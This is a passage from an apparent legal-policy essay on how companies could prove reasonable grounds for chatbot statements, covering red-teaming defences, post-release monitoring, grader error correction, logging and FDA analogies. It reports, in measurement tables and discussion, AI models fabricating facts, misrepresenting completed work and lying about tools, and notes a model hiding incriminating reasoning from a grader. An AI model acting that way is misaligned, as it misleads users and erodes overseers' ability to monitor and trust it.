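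American states already make a company's knowledge central to their lawsuits. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accused OpenAI of pursuing profit "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT". Klibanoff (2026) reports in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Texas made much the same accusation in October and asked for a court-appointed evaluator to approve new models. Internal test logs are an obvious place to look for proof of these allegations.

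### The incentive not to look

When the claimant has to prove negligence, a company may be safer without a log. A log of a fault that the company found and didn't repair proves that it knew of the fault, and the claimant may find no such proof if the company never tested.

A reverse onus removes most of this advantage, because the company needs records to defend itself. Ignoring a fault is then about as risky for the company as never looking for it, and the safest course is to find and fix faults. A company could still make the tests easy by giving its testers little time or keeping them away from subjects where it expects trouble, so a court should ask who chose the subjects.

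Companies can also use legal privilege to hide bad results. Privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers for legal advice, and some documents prepared for litigation. A company might have its lawyers commission the red-teaming and then refuse to disclose the report. Routine testing before a launch fits these categories poorly because its main purpose is to improve the product. Privilege also does not protect the underlying facts.

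Secrecy is also less useful under a reverse onus because the company needs evidence to win. If it discloses only the favourable part of a privileged report, it may have to disclose the rest. But it could first run a confidential exercise to learn where the bot fails, then run a public one that avoids those subjects. This might work because courts generally do not hold a claim of privilege against the party that makes it. A legislature could prevent it by requiring any company that relies on red-teaming to disclose all its tests of the same system on the same subject.

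### Defences for companies that test

Legislators can also encourage testing by protecting companies from liability for violations they find. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Section 552.105(e) of the chapter it created, *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), bars courts from holding a defendant liable if the defendant discovers a violation through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing". The defence can also apply if the defendant discovers the violation through feedback from other people, or through an internal review if it substantially complies with a recognised risk framework.

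The defence does not expressly require the company to fix anything. A separate section gives companies 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies them, but the testing defence doesn't refer to it. Read literally, the defence would protect a company that found a violation and didn't fix it. A court might be reluctant to accept that reading, since it would reward the pharmacy chain's worse decision.

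The defence would rarely matter for a false statement. Apart from disclosure duties, the Act mainly bans uses of AI with a particular intent, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully, and an invented refund period violates none of these bans. The Act also presumes that companies used reasonable care, rather than requiring them to prove it, and customers cannot sue under it. It gives test records no special privilege. After a complaint, the attorney general may demand a company's performance metrics and the system's known limitations.

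The defence also applies only to actions brought under the Act's own penalty section. Texas brought its October case against OpenAI under consumer protection laws, according to *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* (Kite, 2026). Finding a fault through red-teaming would therefore not automatically protect OpenAI in that case.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt with discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, had a better-designed defence. The insurance publisher IRMI says that to use it, a company had to discover a violation through feedback, red-teaming or similar means and cure it. Rice (2026), in *SB 189*, adds that the company had to follow a recognised risk framework. But on 14 May 2026, before the defence could take effect, the state's governor signed a law replacing the Act.

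The replacement drops the defence and requires companies to keep compliance records for at least three years. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Companies will have 60 days to fix a violation. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* says this right will end in 2030. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes an exception for known or repeated violations. A company that logs a violation and does nothing could therefore lose its chance to fix it before the state sues.

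## Monitoring and records after release

A company needs reasonable grounds at the time of each statement its bot makes, so tests before launch become weaker evidence the longer the bot is in use. Monitoring, which means checking the bot's statements and any complaints about them while customers are using it, gives the company newer evidence that can support or defeat its defence.

The pharmacy chain could check the error rate of its assistant's dosage answers every week against a limit set before launch, such as 1%. A grader (a pharmacist or another model) marks each answer in a random sample from that week as true or false. If the estimated error rate is above the limit, the chain corrects the assistant or stops it from answering dosage questions. Whatever the chain decides, someone records the figures, the decision and the reasons. Food manufacturers similarly check their processes against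 preset limits.

The chain should set the limit before seeing the results, because otherwise it could pick one that the assistant had already met. It should also allow for chance. If six of 1,000 sampled answers are wrong, the estimated error rate is 0.6%, but the 95% interval extends to about 1.3%. A company that has to prove it had reasonable grounds should want the whole interval below the limit. A larger sample narrows the interval. With 18 errors in 3,000 answers, the estimate is still 0.6%, but the interval ends just under 1%.

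### Why release tests lose value

An assistant's correct answer can become wrong after release even if nobody changes the assistant. If a manufacturer lowers the maximum for a children's medicine from six doses a day to four, an assistant that still says six is wrong. The answer key for the release test is then wrong too, so rerunning the test would not reveal the error. Customers' questions also change, for instance when more parents ask about children's fevers in winter.

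A model can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares two versions of GPT-5, labelled 15 August and 3 October. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. The differences are small, but a deployer that had tested only the August version had no results for the October one. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.6 in July 2026, then changed the model in ChatGPT and released new test results a month later in *GPT-5.6 August Updates*.

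Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a model was in use than between it and the next model. They caution that OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during these periods. Whatever the cause, a rate measured in a model's first week may not hold in its tenth week.

Published scores can also be wrong. Nineteen days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's results on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. A deployer that had relied on the original scores would have needed to check whether the corrected ones still supported its decision.

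### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose a model grades 10,000 of the assistant's answers and flags 4% as false. Some flags will be mistakes, and the grader will also miss some false answers. To correct for this, the chain has pharmacists mark some of the same answers and works out two figures. Sensitivity is the share of false answers that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of true answers that it passes. If the "true rate" is the real share of false answers, then

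flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, this is

(0.04 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 2.3%

About 227 of the 10,000 answers are false, and the grader flags about 205 of them. It also flags about 195 true answers, so nearly half of its 400 flags are mistakes.

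The estimate depends heavily on specificity, because most answers are true. If the pharmacists checked only 500 true answers, the real specificity could easily be 97% or 99%, which would put the error rate at 1.1% or 3.4%. If the grader flagged only 1% of answers, the estimated error rate would be −1.1%, which is impossible and would suggest that the specificity figure is probably too low. The chain should also measure sensitivity and specificity on dosage answers, since a grader that is good at checking opening hours may be bad at checking doses.

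### Error rates in real use

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports error rates on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A model with web access graded the answers. The rates are in the card's chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*:

| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
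| GPT-5 Main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

When people independently checked claims, they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI trusted the grader anyway, because a manual review of the disagreements suggested that the grader correctly found more errors than the people did. An agreement rate combines sensitivity and specificity, so readers can't use it to correct the figures in the table. The ranking of the models is probably more dependable than the rates, since the same grader marked all four.

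Aigazine reports that, according to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2, 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong and 5.8% of its answers had a major error. On the same card, the rates for GPT-5 Thinking were 1.1% and 7.3%. GPT-5 Thinking's error rate for claims was three quarters lower than the 4.5% on its original card, but its rate for answers was 50% higher. The prompts, the grading or the model must have changed between the two measurements. A company measuring progress would therefore need to compare GPT-5.2's 0.8% with the 1.1% on the same card, not with the original 4.5%.

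More recent figures come from real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release in March 2026. Williams and colleagues graded these conversations using a method they had fixed in advance. Several of their categories involve false statements, and the rates below are per 100,000 answers.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
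| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

The forecast for lying about tools was close, but the one for fabricated facts predicted a large fall, when in fact the rate rose. If OpenAI had set a limit of 200 fabrications per 100,000 answers, the forecast would have put GPT-5.4 within that limit, but the model would have exceeded it in use.

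These are rates of flagged answers, without the correction for grader mistakes, which matters a great deal when the fault is so rare. A grader with a specificity of 99.7% would flag about 300 of every 100,000 faultless answers, which is nearly the whole figure for fabricated facts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the judge for this category has lower precision, so a larger share of its flags are false alarms.

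"Fabricated facts" is probably also a narrower category than factual errors. Williams and colleagues class it as misaligned behaviour, and their grader reads the model's reasoning, so it may not count honest mistakes. However, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A lower rate of deception in a future model could therefore mean that it deceives less or that the grader detects less of its deception.

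The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attachments, and companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models. A shop whose support bot runs on GPT-5.4 could not rely on these figures and would have to collect its own.

The hallucination tests in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards use conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use, so the rates are useful mainly for comparing models.

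### Whether a developer can check its model's answers

In the Walters case, OpenAI relied on a statement by its expert, White, that it was "not technically feasible" for a developer to monitor the factual accuracy of outputs, because the model writes almost instantly and its answers depend on context. White added that intervening in real time would undercut the main benefit of such a model, producing new text in seconds.

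White's objection about speed applies only to checking answers before users see them. Even in 2024, a company could have paid people to check a sample afterwards. Nine months after filing White's evidence, OpenAI published the GPT-5 system card, which included error rates measured by an automated fact-checker.

A company can also afford to check a sample of answers. For two public tests, OpenAI had one model list the factual claims in an answer and then check them on the web in batches of up to ten. An ordinary answer with about eight claims would therefore need two model runs, one to list the claims and one to check them, plus the searches. If this cost five times as much as writing the answer, checking one answer in 1,000 would add 0.5% to the cost of writing answers, compared with 500% for checking every answer.

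OpenAI now runs other kinds of checks on a large scale. For GPT-5.6, it scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe outputs in real time. For GPT-6 Astra, it monitors all external use in which the model operates tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". These systems show that a developer can inspect outputs automatically while people are using the model. However, they look for dangerous content and misaligned actions, so they don't show that OpenAI could check facts equally well.

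The remaining difficulty is that the checks make mistakes. If the pharmacy chain held back every answer its grader flagged, it would stop 400 of 10,000, including 195 true ones. About 23 of the 9,600 answers it sent would be false, so the error rate would fall from 2.3% to 0.24%. A pharmacist could review the 400. This tradeoff seems worthwhile for doses, where the chain can also check answers against the official leaflet. It would be less worthwhile for a general chatbot, because the checker has to search the web and many users would have to wait. Waiting matters less for a support email like Sam's, which could have gone out a minute later.

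White's statement is therefore still defensible if it means that a developer cannot reliably verify every answer from a general chatbot before showing it. It does not excuse a developer from measuring how often the answers are wrong, or from checking a narrow bot's answers against the company's records.

### What a record of one answer can show

OpenAI could reconstruct Riehl's conversation in detail because it had kept records. The records showed what he typed in each session and that ChatGPT first replied to the link one second after he sent it. Account records showed when he had signed up and paid, and an employee's affidavit identified the model as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Screenshots showed the warning under the text box.

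Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that courts should treat such logs as the main evidence when an AI system causes harm. In a case about invented court decisions, for example, a judge could check whether the system distinguished generated text from retrieved sources, gave links and told the lawyer to verify the citations. For a disputed answer from the pharmacy's assistant, the useful entries would be these:

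| Entry | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the model, instructions and documents | Which test results apply to the answer |
| Passages retrieved | Whether the assistant had the right leaflet, and whether it supported the dose |
| Checks run and their results | Whether a safeguard passed the answer, failed or never ran |
| Confidence | Whether the chain's own system doubted the answer |
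| Text and warning on the screen | What the customer could have relied on |

A product name is not enough for the first entry, as the two versions of GPT-5 illustrate. The retrieved passages show what was available to the model, but not that the model used it. Keeping the passages is still better than keeping links, because a web page may have changed by the time of the trial. Some products already do this. V7 Labs' *GPT-6 Astra, Quoted Sources, and Complete Run Transcripts* (2026) announces a feature that shows the quoted text behind an answer and another that keeps every message a user sent.

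Yao also wants the logs to be tamper-evident. One common method gives each entry a digital fingerprint calculated partly from the previous entry's fingerprint, so that a later change to one entry creates a detectable mismatch. If the company's logs are missing or selective, Yao would let the court assume the missing records would hurt the company's case, or shift the burden of proof to the company. The reasonable-grounds rule already puts that burden on the company, so a company could have excellent test results for version 12 of its assistant and still lose because it can't prove that version 12 gave the disputed answer.

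### How a complaint changes the company's position

An answer is much more likely to be false if a customer has complained about it. Suppose 2.3% of the assistant's answers are false, and customers complain about 20% of the false answers and 0.5% of the true ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the chain would receive about 46 justified complaints and 49 mistaken ones. About 48% of the answers that drew complaints would be false, compared with 2.3% of all answers.

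The chain can't reasonably keep trusting that answer until someone has checked it. How quickly it should act depends on the possible harm. A complaint about a child's dose justifies blocking similar answers within the hour, but a complaint about opening times could wait a few days.

The complaint doesn't remove the grounds the chain had for believing the answer when it first gave it. But if a customer has received the false answer and not yet ordered, the chain should use its logs to find her and tell her the correct answer, because section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act requires the chain to have reasonable grounds for its belief until the contract is made.

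A company can also turn complaints into tests. OpenAI uses conversations that users flagged to measure whether a new model makes any error and whether it repeats the error the user reported. GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the reported ones significantly less often. A company that fixes the errors its users report may therefore have made much less progress on its model's other errors.

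A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a bot is accurate. Customers report only the errors they notice, and a parent who gives a child the wrong dose on the bot's advice may never learn of the mistake if the child shows no harm. Estimating the bot's error rate still requires checking a random sample of its answers.

### The EU's duties on logs and monitoring

The EU AI Act requires monitoring and automatic event logs for high-risk systems, which include AI used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products. Providers (roughly, the companies that develop the systems or market them under their own name) and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, requires otherwise.

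Under Article 72, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* reproduces as amended, providers must also have a plan for monitoring their systems after release. They must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime so that they can identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027.

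None of these duties applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

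Even then, the rules won't cover most of the bots discussed here, because a shop's support bot is not normally high-risk. They could cover a dosage assistant if it counts as a medical device. The Act also doesn't require a company to prove to a customer that it had reasonable grounds for a statement. But a provider that follows the Act will have a monitoring plan, performance data and logs, which would be useful evidence.

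In England, a customer generally has six years to sue for breach of contract. A company that deletes its logs after six months, as soon as the Act allows, could comply with the Act and still have no record of the disputed answer if it later has to defend itself in court.

### The conflict with privacy

A chatbot's log contains the customer's messages as well as the bot's answers, and a customer asking a pharmacy about doses may reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a child's name. The amended Act states that EU data protection law still applies to personal data handled under the Act. Data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. It also lets people ask for deletion, although a company can refuse if it needs the data to defend itself against a legal claim.

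This exception doesn't justify keeping every conversation for years in case somebody sues. The chain could delete most conversations after a few months and keep those that led to a complaint. For the deleted conversations, it could keep the version, the sources and the check results without the customer's identity. The chain could still estimate an error rate from these records, but it might be unable to match one to a customer who later sues.

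Users' privacy choices also affect which conversations a company measures. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded Temporary Chats. People who refuse may ask about more sensitive topics, where the error rate could differ. A company should state whose conversations it measured, and could test the missing topics with its own questions.

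A missing record should count less against a company if the customer had asked it to delete the conversation. Otherwise customers could have the company's evidence deleted and then sue, which would give companies a reason to resist deletion requests. The customer may still have a screenshot, as Moffatt did, but it would not show which version of the bot gave the answer or what checks the company had run.

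## How drug law makes the seller prove its claims

American drug companies have carried a similar burden for decades. Before a company can sell a new medicine, it must prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and works for its stated use. The reasonable-grounds rule would apply later, only once a customer had sued over a false statement.

### How the burden moved to the maker

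Under the first federal drug law, from 1906, companies didn't have to submit anything before selling a drug, and officials had to prove that a label was false and misleading to get the drug off the market. After the Supreme Court held that the law did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure, Congress banned such claims in 1912, but only if the seller intended to defraud.

Officials therefore had to show that the seller knew the product was worthless. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) gives the example of Banbar, a horsetail weed extract that a former shirt salesman sold as a diabetes treatment. The government showed the jury death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury still found for the salesman. Prosecutors would have much the same difficulty with the Law Commission's example of an AI system that deceives investors, because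 they too would have to prove what somebody knew.

In 1937 a Tennessee company sold an untested liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, that contained a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. It killed 107 people, many of them children. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 then required makers to prove that a new drug was safe before selling it. But if the FDA didn't act on an application in time, the drug was approved automatically.

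Congress removed that advantage in 1962, after the sleeping pill thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects in Western Europe. Since then, a company has needed the FDA's express approval to sell a new drug and has had to provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The evidence requirement came out of Senate hearings on the poor science behind many drugs.

The statute defines substantial evidence as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, from which such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has its claimed effect when used as the label describes. This resembles the test for reasonable grounds, with experts in place of the reasonable person. Doubt also counts against the company, because the Code of Federal Regulations lets the FDA refuse approval when there is too little information to tell whether a drug is safe.

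### What the review of older drugs found

The 1962 law also applied to drugs already on sale. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* explains that the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences and its research council to assess more than 3,400 drugs that it had approved based on safety alone. Expert panels rated the claims on each label, using categories such as "effective", "probably effective", "possibly effective" and "ineffective". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of drug efficacy study evaluations in labeling and advertising* (2001) says the panels' 1969 report described the evidence as poor.

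By 1984 the FDA had classified 2,225 of 3,443 products as effective and 1,051 as not effective, with 167 still pending. Almost a third had failed, although doctors had been prescribing some of them for decades. A drug failed if nobody had produced adequate evidence that it worked, which did not prove it was useless. The result suggests that millions of satisfied users are weak evidence that a chatbot's answers are right. Patients who would have recovered anyway often credit the pill, and customers often don't notice that an answer was wrong.

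The review was also slow. The FDA issued its final decision on one group of hormone tablets on 27 May 2026, in a case whose file number dates from 1976. Drugs can stay on the market while their cases are open, so the burden of proof puts little pressure on the seller. While companies waited for final rulings, the FDA made them print ratings such as "possibly effective" in a prominent box, which gave doctors more information than a general warning would have.

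### What makes a trial count

Suppose a company gives a cold remedy to 100 people and 90 feel better within ten days. This is almost no evidence that the remedy works, because most colds clear up in that time anyway. *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, therefore defines the purpose of a trial as separating the drug's effect from other influences, such as natural recovery, the placebo effect and biased observation.

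A control group accounts for natural recovery by showing what happens to similar patients who get a placebo or another treatment. Randomization assigns patients to the two groups by chance, so that doctors can't give the new drug to the healthier ones. In a blinded trial, the patients and the people assessing them don't know who received the drug, so their hopes can't affect the result.

Before the trial, the company also writes a protocol that fixes the method, the main outcome and the analysis. By a common convention, a trial succeeds if a useless drug would produce a result at least that good no more than 2.5% of the time. If the company could measure 20 independent outcomes and choose the best, a useless drug would pass on at least one of them about 40% of the time (1 − 0.975²⁰). An AI company can likewise choose the most favorable results if it decides which questions to count after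 testing its chatbot.

FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies, says that even a randomized, blinded trial may not count if many patients drop out, because the missing results could bias the comparison. Chatbot testers would create a similar bias if they discarded the questions on which their graders disagreed, since those are likely to be the hard ones.

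The FDA prefers trials that measure how patients feel, function or survive. A company may instead use a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size, but it must provide evidence that a drug's effect on the surrogate predicts a real benefit. A benchmark score is also a surrogate. OpenAI's expert cited benchmarks in *Walters*, and a regulator applying this principle would have asked for evidence that they predict how accurately ChatGPT summarises lawsuits.

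FDA's *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations Part 4* also requires a company that requests a hearing to submit the studies it relies on, including all protocols and raw data, so the regulator sees more than the company's summary. Approval covers only the use on the label. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses, but the company generally may not promote it for those uses.

### One trial or two

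The statute refers to "investigations" in the plural, and for decades the FDA required two successful trials by default. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial but only about a 0.06% chance of passing two (0.025 × 0.025). Since 1997, the law has also let the FDA accept one trial with "confirmatory evidence", such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease.

That exception has gradually become the norm. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 new drugs were more often approved on one study than on any other number. Then, in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced that the FDA would normally require only one. Both were leading the agency's work at the time, Makary as commissioner. The FDA's draft guide followed in June, and comments closed on 22 September.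 *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, published in Clinical Supply Leader on 3 December, still described the guide as a draft.

The statute hasn't changed, and the FDA can still ask for a second trial. But Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the agency may now have to justify asking for one, which would move a little of the burden back to the government.

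Prasad and Makary argue that two badly designed trials can mislead as easily as one, and that a single trial costs $30 million to $150 million. Former FDA officials interviewed in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the single-trial policy. Clinical Supply Leader reports that in September, leaders of the European Medicines Agency opposed making one trial a "rigid, default position".

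How much a second trial adds depends on how likely the drug was to work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and each trial passes 90% of the drugs that work and 2.5% of those that don't. After one trial, 90 good drugs and about 22 useless ones pass, so a fifth of the drugs that pass are useless. A second trial leaves 81 good drugs and probably at most one useless one. If 500 of the 1,000 drugs worked, fewer than 3% of those passing a single trial would be useless. The FDA's draft agrees that prior odds matter and says the usual 2.5% limit may be too lax for a drug that is unlikely to work.

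The calculation matters for an AI company that tries 50 versions of its bot's instructions and keeps the one with the best score. Some of that score will be luck, so the company should test the winner again on new questions, ideally written by someone else. One system that Das and colleagues tested hallucinated far more often on an expert's questions than on the main set. The FDA likewise considers two different trials more persuasive than two identical ones, because identical trials share any hidden flaw.

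### Duties after approval

A trial may be too small to reveal rare side effects. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also note that trial participants commonly differ in health from the people who will use the drug. Companies must therefore report harmful events after approval, and since 1993 doctors and patients have been able to report them directly to the FDA through its MedWatch system. The agency usually responds to a new risk by adding it to the label, but it can also restrict a drug or, in rare cases, have it withdrawn.

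These duties work badly when a company has little reason to hurry. According to the National Center for Health Research's *FDA Approved — And Ineffective*, the FDA approved the bladder drug Elmiron on the condition that its maker do a second study. The study took 18 years and found that patients did no better on Elmiron than on a sugar pill, yet the drug stayed on sale. A promise to test an AI system after launch would need a deadline and a consequence for missing it.

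### How tests of AI statements compare

| | New drug in the US | Typical company chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Congress and the FDA | The company |
| Is the test fixed beforehand? | Yes, in a protocol | Only if the company chooses |
| What use does it cover? | The use on the label | Often anything a user asks |
| Who sees the data? | The FDA | The company, while others get a summary at most |
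| What if the product changes? | Major changes need approval | The company or its developer can change it at any time |

The first difference may be the hardest for companies. A drug company can discuss its plan with the FDA years before it applies for approval, and the FDA wants to have that discussion before the final, largest trials. An AI company under the reasonable-grounds rule would find out how much evidence a court considers enough only after a customer had sued.

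Some requirements for drug trials don't apply to testing a bot. A test of whether a bot states the right return period doesn't need a control group, because testers can check its answer against the shop's policy. The company would need a control group if it claimed that the bot made fewer mistakes than its staff. Blinding is still useful because a grader who knows which system wrote an answer may grade it more generously.

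An AI company also has a weaker excuse for not testing than a drug company does. It can ask its model thousands of questions in a day, and having experts mark the answers costs far less than a clinical trial. Writing down the questions, the pass mark and the planned analysis beforehand adds almost nothing to the cost.

### A trial also proves an average

Suppose 40% of patients in a trial improve on a drug and 30% improve on a placebo. The drug helps about ten more patients in every 100, but the trial doesn't show which ones, and 60 of the 100 don't improve. *FDA Survey Finds Americans Don't Really Understand Drug Approvals* (Brennan, 2019) reports that only 25.1% of the 1,744 American adults surveyed understood that an approved drug will not necessarily help most people who take it.

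Drug law can accept averages as evidence because the maker's claim is itself about an average. "This drug lowers the risk of a heart attack" remains true even if a particular patient has one. But when a pharmacy bot writes "You can take another dose," the claim is about one customer and can be false however well the bot did in tests. A company could therefore follow drug trials closely to prove that its bot is 98% accurate, but they are only a partial guide to defending a single answer.

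Drug approval is a better model for the decision to let the bot answer at all. The FDA has to decide whether a drug will do more good than harm among the people likely to take it, knowing that it will harm some of them. A company has to make a similar decision before it lets a bot answer dosage questions.

### Advance plans for changes to AI devices

A drug's formula may stay the same for decades, while a chatbot can change every month. If a company makes a new form of an approved drug, such as a syrup, drug law may let it rely on the original trials if it shows that the drug reaches similar levels in the body. Language models have no equivalent measurement. Two versions with the same overall score can give different answers about children's doses, so an AI company has to rerun the relevant tests when it changes its model.

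The FDA has a more useful method for medical devices that contain AI, called a predetermined change control plan. Congress authorised these plans in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on using them for AI two years later. The manufacturer submits a plan listing future changes with its application for the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

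A plan has three parts, which describe the intended changes, set out how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For the pharmacy chain's dosage assistant, the first part might allow monthly updates to reflect new leaflets. The second might require each version to answer 1,000 new dosage questions with no more than four errors before release, which would keep the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate below 1%. The third might assess whether learning a new leaflet could make the assistant worse at answering questions about other drugs.

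This approach suits AI because the regulator approves a procedure once and the company can then reuse it. It also prevents the company from lowering the pass mark when a new version does badly. But the plan covers only changes the maker foresaw, within the device's intended use. A deployer that rents a model would struggle to follow such a plan if the developer could replace the model without notice, so it would need a contract that let it keep the old version until the new one had passed its tests.

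Most shop bots are not medical devices, so the FDA will never see a plan for them. Their owners could still write and date one. In court, the plan would show that the company had decided what counted as good enough before it knew how the new version had performed.

### Whether AI systems should need approval before sale

Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposes a federal agency that would classify algorithms by their design, complexity and potential for harm. The agency could keep dangerous algorithms off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective, and restrict how people used them afterwards. Tutt argues that criminal law and private lawsuits will not be enough to deal with the harm that complex algorithms cause.

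Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale make a similar case in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024). To get a license, developers would have to show before release that a high-risk system was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate to its purpose and correctable. They argue that regulators have relied too much on acting after harm has occurred, even though the harm was foreseeable and victims had little chance of redress.

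The argument that requiring approval prevents harm is strong where a false answer can kill. Damages can't bring back a child who died from too much medicine, and Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed 107 people before Congress acted. Approval would also protect people whose losses are too small to sue over, such as the Cursor users who were told about a made-up policy.

#### Delay

The main objection is delay. By 2002, the FDA aimed to review applications for new drugs within ten months, but in 2026 OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT about a month after publishing its system card. A ten-month review might keep customers on an older, less accurate model.

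Critics of the FDA have long argued that its caution does this kind of harm. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) presents a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, whose model predicted that companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year without the 1962 law. The actual average was about 16. The estimate assumes that nothing else important changed in 1962. It also counts every missing drug as a loss, though the review of older drugs suggests that some would have been useless. Patients who would have benefited from the others still lost out, and a regulator may give them too little weight because nobody can name them.

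A change control plan would reduce the delay for routine updates. It would help less with an entirely new model, whose faults the company may not be able to predict.

#### Cost and large firms

Approval also favours large companies, because a startup with 100 customers might have to pay for the same application as a company with 100 million. Drug law offers a partial answer. The maker of a generic drug doesn't have to repeat the original trials and only has to show that its version is equivalent. A small deployer could similarly rely on the developer's tests of the underlying model and test only what it had added, such as its own instructions and documents. The saving would be smaller than for a generic drug, because those additions can change the model's answers a great deal. The developer would also have to share its results.

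#### No fixed use

The hardest objection to answer is that a chatbot has no fixed use. An FDA reviewer can ask whether a pill lowers blood pressure because that is the use stated on its label. ChatGPT answers questions about drugs, tax and fireworks, and no trial could cover them all. An agency could approve particular uses instead of the whole model, so a company would need permission to sell a dosage assistant but not a general chatbot. People would still ask the general chatbot about doses, much as doctors prescribe approved drugs for unapproved uses, but without a doctor involved.

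In the United States, the free speech problem would also be more severe for a general chatbot. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before someone may speak, and companies would argue that a law requiring a licence for a chatbot does this. Approval is therefore most practical for narrow products with a stated purpose and serious risks, many of which medical device law may already cover.

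#### What approval would do to lawsuits

Approval could also leave customers worse off if it protected the company from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of a heart catheter barred a patient's claims under state law. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a patient to sue over the warnings on an approved drug. Legislators who required approval for AI systems would have to choose between these results. If they followed *Riegel*, a parent whose child fell ill after an approved assistant gave the wrong dose might have no claim, even if the company had received complaints about the same answer after approval.

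## How food law divides the burden of proof

Food law also puts a burden of proof on sellers, but what they must prove and when varies. An American company must show that a new additive is safe before selling it. A British shop accused of selling mislabelled food can escape conviction by proving that it was careful. The British rule is closer to the reasonable-grounds rule, because nobody has to prove anything until something has gone wrong.

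### Additives that companies judge for themselves

Since 1958, American law has required FDA approval for most substances that companies deliberately add to food. The company must show a "reasonable certainty of no harm" when people use the substance as intended. The standard allows a little doubt because nobody can prove that an ingredient will never hurt anyone. Any serious doubt counts against the company.

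A substance is exempt from this process if it is generally recognized as safe, or GRAS. FDA's *Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* explains that qualified experts must generally agree that the substance has been adequately shown to be safe for its intended use. If people ate it before 1958, long experience can be enough to show this. A newer substance normally needs the same quantity and quality of scientific evidence as an approved additive.

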